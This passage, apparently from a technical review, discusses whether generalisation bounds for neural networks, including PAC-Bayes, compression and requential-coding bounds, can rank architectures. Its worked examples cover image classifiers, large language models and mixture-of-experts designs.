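Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, because changes in training that barely affect test error can change the measures enormously. Their main example is the path norm, one of the more successful measures in the earlier studies. They trained a 50-layer residual network on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images in three ways, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight:

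| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm with few images | As the training set grows | After the network fits all its training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.01 | About 100,000 | Falls steadily | Declines slowly |
| Adam, 0.01 | About 0.1 | Rises and falls | Keeps rising |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1 million | Falls about ten-thousandfold | Rises moderately |

Test error stayed on a similar scale in all three cases. In another test, the researchers replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones. As that share grew, the path norm moved in opposite directions depending on whether Adam's learning rate was 0.01 or 0.001.

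One reason is that many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and different optimisers find solutions with different norms. Zhang and Louis also proved that two training runs of a network with normalisation layers can give identical predictions at every step while the weights grow far larger in one run. Any measure that depends on the absolute size of the weights will then assign different values to the same function.

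Using one optimiser and learning rate throughout could avoid part of the problem, but different architectures often need different learning rates to train well. If their learning rates differ, a difference between two path norms may come from the learning rate. Even a stable measure can rank networks wrongly. The number of weights was among the most stable measures in their tests, but it ranked depths backwards in the 2019 study.

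The PAC-Bayes measure that Zhang and Louis examined most closely was less sensitive to training settings. It combines the size of the weights with the amount of noise they tolerate, much like the PAC-Bayes measure in the table of correlations. However, it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same residual network, which makes far more errors on CIFAR-10. The random-network bound ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked how fast error fell with more data. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because the random-network bound used two-class versions of the datasets.

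Louis helped develop the bound that does best in this comparison, and the test suits it. The bound is calculated without the trained network, so it can't change with the optimiser, and a designer learns nothing about accuracy from its stability. The result on data complexity is more informative, because the bound could have failed there. But distinguishing handwritten digits from colour photographs is much easier than distinguishing two residual networks trained on the same photographs. Zhang and Louis accept that the bound may reflect the performance of the Gaussian process more than that of the trained network, and they recommend it as a reference point for testing other measures.

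### What the impossibility results rule out

Some of these failures may be unavoidable for certain kinds of bound. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter studied bounds that limit the difference between true and training error in both directions, for all the networks training is likely to produce. They constructed data on which even the tightest such bound is loose for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the result extends to bounds whose penalty depends on the data only through the trained network, including standard PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that several published norm-based bounds grow as the training set grows, while the true error falls.

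The proof uses specially constructed data, so such bounds might still be tight on natural images. The result also doesn't rule out bounds that use the training data in other ways, limit the error in only one direction, or certify a network through a surrogate, as Bazinet and colleagues did. It doesn't apply to the random-network bound because that bound covers only networks with no training errors and gives an upper limit on their true error.

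Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, for overparameterised networks, no bound that uses only the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every data source and every training method. Overparameterised networks are those flexible enough to fit almost any labels.

Suppose a network fits all its training labels. Its labels for all other images might also be correct, or the true labels of those images might be random. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound is the same, but the true error is zero in the first case and about 50% in the second (with two classes). A bound that is valid in the second case must therefore be very loose in the first. Held-out images provide evidence about which case holds. Without them, a tight bound needs an assumption about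 the data or the training method. For example, the random-network bound is tight only when the true labels resemble those that random networks tend to produce.

### Tight bounds and correct rankings

These theorems limit how close a bound can be to the true error, but a designer choosing between architectures only needs to rank them correctly. A bound that was always 1.4 times the true error, as the formula above gives for an exponent of about 0.3, would rank every candidate correctly. A bound that was always within one percentage point of the true error could still misrank two networks whose errors differ by half a point. In the 2019 study, the path norm ranked networks of different depths almost perfectly, although the published bounds based on such norms are vacuous.

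Zhang and Louis find the opposite problem in a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues, which is separate from that group's work on the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues compress a network and then bound the compressed version's error. Their bound is among the tightest available, but most of its numerical value came from the compressed network's training error, which rose towards its test error as the training set grew. The KL divergence, which should reflect how hard the problem is to learn, hardly changed with the number of examples and looked similarly flat for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Such a bound can be a good guarantee for the compressed network but give little information about the original one.

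Upper bounds alone can't prove that one network is more accurate than another, because either network's true error may be far below its bound. A designer would also need a lower limit on the worse network's error, which held-out data can give. If two networks misclassify 5% and 6% of 10,000 held-out images, the difference is about three standard errors, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

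## Generalisation bounds and architecture choice for language models

A compression bound sets an upper limit on a network's error on new data, and the limit is lower when the network can be stored in fewer bits. Most guarantees for large language models are of this kind, because a bound for a network with a billion weights is vacuous unless the weights contain far less information than their number suggests.

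### A penalty for stored bits

As with the two-part code, a network that takes B bits in a code fixed before seeing the data has a prior probability of 2^−B, so choosing it gives a KL divergence of B log 2 nats. The PAC-Bayes bound becomes

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( (B log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of independent examples and Δ is the range of the loss. The guarantee covers the trained network itself, not a noisy version of it.

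B doesn't include the architecture because the receiver already has it. The correction for comparing many architectures is negligible compared with the millions or billions of bits needed to encode the weights.

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their log loss has no upper limit. Researchers impose a limit by mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into the predictions. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 13.1 nats.

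### Bounds that required worse models

Zhou and colleagues (2018) used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet-scale image classifiers. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first such bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated each document as one example because the tokens within a document depend on each other. That leaves few examples compared with the number of weights, so the network must compress to an extremely small size for the bound to be non-vacuous.

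They trained GPT-2 in several restricted ways. One was to allow only low-rank changes to the random starting weights, which need far fewer numbers than the full weight matrices. Another was to train only in a random subspace, as in the code that Blier and Ollivier tested on MNIST. SubLoRA combines the two. The results are in bits per token, and guessing takes 15.62 bits:

| Training | Bound | Validation loss |
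|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary | 70.76 (vacuous) | 4.35 |

The bound ranked the three compressed models correctly but put the ordinary model last, although that model predicted far better than the others. A loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and 10.53 bits to choosing among about 1,500. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged that the SubLoRA model often wrote ungrammatical text.

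Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as an example, instead of each document. Their theorem allows each token to depend on the earlier ones, but it only bounds the average loss on new next tokens drawn after the contexts in the training data, not after new contexts. Counting tokens gave billions of examples instead of millions, so the models could keep many more bits. Rounding the weights of existing models compressed them enough, and the rounded models still wrote good text.

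The new bounds were better for smaller models. For LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bits per weight, the bounds were 4.28, 4.51 and 6.39 bits per token. The largest model takes 140 billion bits, or 0.117 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the dataset. With a loss range of about 15 bits, this adds a penalty of about 3 bits per token to its bound, compared with 1 bit for the smallest model. The larger models had lower training losses, but not by enough to offset their larger penalties. Bounds for GPT-2 models also rose with size, from 7.61 to 10.47 bits, although the larger models did better on nearly every language test.

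The same study contains one of the few comparisons of different designs, using GPT-2 models trained with three ways of building large weight matrices from fewer numbers. The bounds were 7.65 bits for Monarch matrices, 7.85 for low-rank changes and 8.03 for Kronecker products. Monarch and Kronecker had the best validation losses, so choosing the lowest bound would have selected a good design, even though the bounds ranked Kronecker last.

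### Bits per training token

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound that improves with size when the training data grow too. They assumed 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. Their bound for a rounded and smoothed model is

expected loss ≤ training loss + c log V + √(2c) + Σ√c + rounding loss,

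where c is the model's code length in nats per training token, V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures how widely the loss varies between tokens. The largest penalty is now proportional to c instead of √c, which helps when c is small.

Take a model stored at 3 bits per weight:

1. With 20 tokens per weight, the model takes 3/20 = 0.15 bits per training token, so c = 0.104 nats.
2. With 50,000 possible tokens, log V is 10.8, and c log V is 1.13 nats.
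3. The smoothing term √(2c) adds 0.46.
4. If Σ is 0.1 and rounding raises the loss by 0.1, the last two terms add 0.13.

The terms added to the training loss total about 1.7 nats per token, which Finzi and colleagues round to 1.8. Their typical training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.7 nats, well below the 10.8 nats for guessing tokens uniformly at random.

They tested the bound on Pythia models stored at 4 bits per weight, and it fell as the models grew. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding its weights didn't work properly. Training loss, Σ and the rounding loss all decreased with size. The two largest penalties stayed the same, because they depend only on the number of bits per weight and tokens per weight.

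That also limits the bound's use for choosing an architecture. Two designs with equal numbers of weights, tokens and bits per weight have the same c, so their bounds differ only in training loss, Σ and rounding loss. The bound then ranks them in much the same order as training loss does, unless one is much harder to round. Finzi and colleagues didn't intend it for this purpose, and wrote that a bound sensitive to small differences between architectures, yet simple enough for a short formula, is "likely impossible".

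They also used the earlier estimate of the information in the weights, the prequential code length minus the final model's loss. This estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of model size, which suggests that large models have many more weights than they need to store this information. But the model can't be reconstructed from this difference, so the resulting bound wasn't rigorous.

### Requential coding

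Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a code that is both short and rigorous. It describes a model, called the student, by the choices that determined its training data. It works as follows:

1. Sender and receiver start with the same student, training procedure and random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The shared seed gives both sides the same list.
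3. The sender also has a teacher, usually a network of the same design that trains on real text. Using the teacher's probabilities, the sender accepts one candidate by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random sample from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
5. Both sides train the student on the batch and repeat the process.

The receiver ends up with exactly the same student without ever having the teacher or the real data. If Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P the student's, a message takes on average at most

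KL(Q ‖ P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q ‖ P)) + 5.21 bits.

A batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the KL divergence makes up nearly all of this.

Suppose the teacher gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the student gives each 0.5. Encoding a token drawn from the teacher with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit, but the divergence is 0.28 bits. If the student matched the teacher's probabilities, the divergence would be zero, even though the next token would still be uncertain.

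The prequential code has to reproduce the actual training text, so it uses bits on unpredictable words even after the model has stopped learning. Requential coding needs to reproduce only some sample from the teacher, and it needs bits only where the teacher's and student's predictions differ.

Rounding the weights has the opposite weakness of ignoring how the model learned. At 4 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights takes 4 billion bits, even if it was trained on only a few sentences. The requential code for a network trained on so little would be short because there would be few messages to send.

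Nobody could transmit a large model this way in practice, because the sender would have to examine about 2^KL candidates for each batch. If teacher and student differed by only 0.01 bits per token, a batch of 524,288 tokens would need about 2^5,243 candidates. But the bound requires only that the code exists and that its length is known. Qiu and colleagues therefore sampled batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. They also proved that the message length is unlikely to exceed this sum by much. For one model with 100 million weights, they estimated the likely excess at under 1%.

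Two refinements shortened the code without harming the student. The first averages the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes random movements that the student would otherwise have to follow. The second periodically resets the teacher to a copy of the student, then trains the teacher on real text until it recovers its previous loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was.

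### Models of several sizes on two billion tokens

Qiu and colleagues then used the new code length in the formula of Finzi and colleagues to compute bounds for transformers of different sizes, each trained on two billion tokens. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that they split into single characters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats per character. Test loss also fell as the models grew. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-5M, a set of small images, and on FineWeb, a larger collection of web text.

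A code of 4 bits per weight reverses this trend. In the OpenWebText example, the bound's c log V and smoothing terms under this code add up to 0.08 nats for the smallest model and 2.4 for the largest. Even if rounding did no harm, the bound would strongly favour the smallest model.

The requential code also gave tighter bounds when the data grew in proportion to the model. With 20 tokens per weight, the penalty for the largest OpenWebText model was 0.26 nats, while a 4-bit code would give at least 1.16 nats. By the formula, 0.26 nats corresponds to at most about half a bit per weight. On FineWeb, the requential bound was tighter than an idealised 4-bit bound for models with up to a billion weights.

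These results are the best evidence so far that a rigorous bound can track the test loss of language models as they grow, but much weaker evidence that such a bound can be used to choose an architecture. All the networks were eight-block transformers that differed only in width, and simply preferring wider networks would have given the same ranking without any calculation.

Comparing architectures would raise further problems. The guarantee applies to the student, which was trained on generated text, while a designer would normally use a model trained directly on real text. The code length also depends on how closely the student follows its teacher. Better handling of the teacher shortened the code without improving the student, so one architecture could get a smaller bound than another because the coding procedure suited it better.

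### Guarantees for prompts and fine-tuning

Bounds are easier to obtain when most of the model stays fixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies training in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests. The sender and receiver both have the original model, so the message only has to describe the changes to it.

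The researchers first trained a teacher without tight limits on its size, then trained a student to imitate it using very few trainable parameters. For a model with 4 billion weights, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. After compression, the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

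The guarantee assumes that the training prompts are drawn independently from the distribution the model will be used on. For a different distribution, Zhu and colleagues use labelled examples that were not used in training, which gives an ordinary hold-out bound with no compression penalty. With 4,096 fresh prompts, a standard version of this bound would be about 2 percentage points below the measured accuracy at 95% confidence, a much smaller gap than the compression bound leaves.

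There are far fewer possible prompts than possible settings of a model's weights. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a bound for all prompts up to a chosen length. If the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to that length. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) instead used a language model as the prior, which gives natural-sounding prompts short codes. As usual, the prior must not be tuned to the data used to compute the bound. On a small hate-speech task, their best upper bound on the error was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%.

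*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) tightens the inequality. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, instead measure complexity by counting the internal features that a model uses on held-out text. They concede that a standard bound from the same text would be tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises.

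### Pilot runs and scaling curves

Designers of large language models usually choose an architecture by training small versions of each candidate, measuring held-out loss and extrapolating to the full size. A widely used curve, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other constants come from fitting the curve to the pilot runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

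The curve also determines how to divide a computing budget between weights and tokens. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. At the best ratio of 20 tokens per weight, 10²¹ operations are enough to train a model with 2.9 billion weights on 58 billion tokens. Pilot runs can set other choices too, as when Qiu and colleagues tuned the learning rate on a small model and transferred it to the larger ones.

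A made-up example shows why designers need pilot runs of several sizes. Suppose the held-out losses of two architectures follow 2 + 0.80 × s^−0.15 and 2 + 0.90 × s^−0.20, where s is the amount of computation relative to the smallest run:

| Computation | Architecture 1 | Architecture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 2.566 | 2.568 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 2.14 |

The first architecture does better in the smallest run, but the second is better at full size. A designer could predict this by fitting both curves to runs at 1, 10 and 100. The method can still fail if the curves change shape beyond the pilot runs, and the designer cannot detect that from held-out loss at small scale.

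The differences in loss that matter when choosing between architectures are a few hundredths of a nat, while the penalties in the bounds range from a quarter of a nat to several nats. Held-out loss is precise enough to detect these differences. If the loss on a token has a standard deviation of 3 nats, ten million held-out tokens give a standard error of about 0.001 nats, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are correlated. Ten million tokens are only 0.5% of a two-billion-token dataset, so the usual argument for scores that need no held-out data is weak.

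### Training loss as a code length

Language models usually train for at most one pass through their data, so the loss on each batch, recorded before the model trains on it, is a held-out loss. Adding up these losses gives the length of a prequential code for the training data, so a designer who compares training curves is already using a description length. Computing this length requires no retraining or separate test.

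The whole sum can still favour an architecture that predicts worse at the end of training, as in the earlier examples of crossing learning curves. A designer can avoid this by comparing only the last few hundred batches, with both models given the same text in the same order. This is held-out validation, and it is also close to the conditional marginal likelihood with a late start, except that each prediction comes from one set of weights instead of an average over a posterior. The three approaches differ mainly in how much of the training run they include.

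This overlap ends when training repeats data. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the requential penalty rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass. The bound correctly predicted gradual overfitting, which a sum of training losses would not show. Duplicate documents can cause the same problem within a single pass.

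### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A harder test would be to choose between designs of similar size. In a dense model, every token uses all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides some layers into separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more weights without much more computation per token.

No published study seems to have used a bound to choose between trained dense and mixture-of-experts language models and then checked the choice on held-out data. Existing analyses also differ on which weights to count. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a penalty from the weights active for each token, plus a term for the possible routes through the experts. Its authors call the routing term conservative and not a tight description of real models. *Sparsity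 Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) finds that the penalty depends on the total number of weights, however few experts are active. In its experiments on a small network with four experts, test error fell with more data about as fast as the theory allowed. An earlier analysis, *Generalization Error Analysis for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), concluded that using fewer experts can improve generalisation.

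Whether we count all of a model's weights or only those used for each token can decide which architecture is chosen. Suppose a dense model has a billion weights, and a mixture-of-experts model has four billion but uses only a billion for each token. Both train on 20 billion tokens. At 4 bits per weight, the c log V and smoothing terms in the bound of Finzi and colleagues add up to 2.0 nats for the dense model and 7.1 for the mixture-of-experts model. If the dense model has a typical training loss of about 2 nats, the mixture-of-experts model would have the higher bound even if it predicted the training data perfectly. Choosing by the bound would therefore rule it out whatever its test loss.

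Requential coding is better suited to this comparison because its code length doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. A designer could train a dense and a mixture-of-experts student on the same real data, tuning each teacher with equal effort, and check whether the student with the smaller bound also had the lower held-out loss. This would show whether the bound can rank designs, but the designer would already have the held-out losses and wouldn't need the bound to choose between the two.
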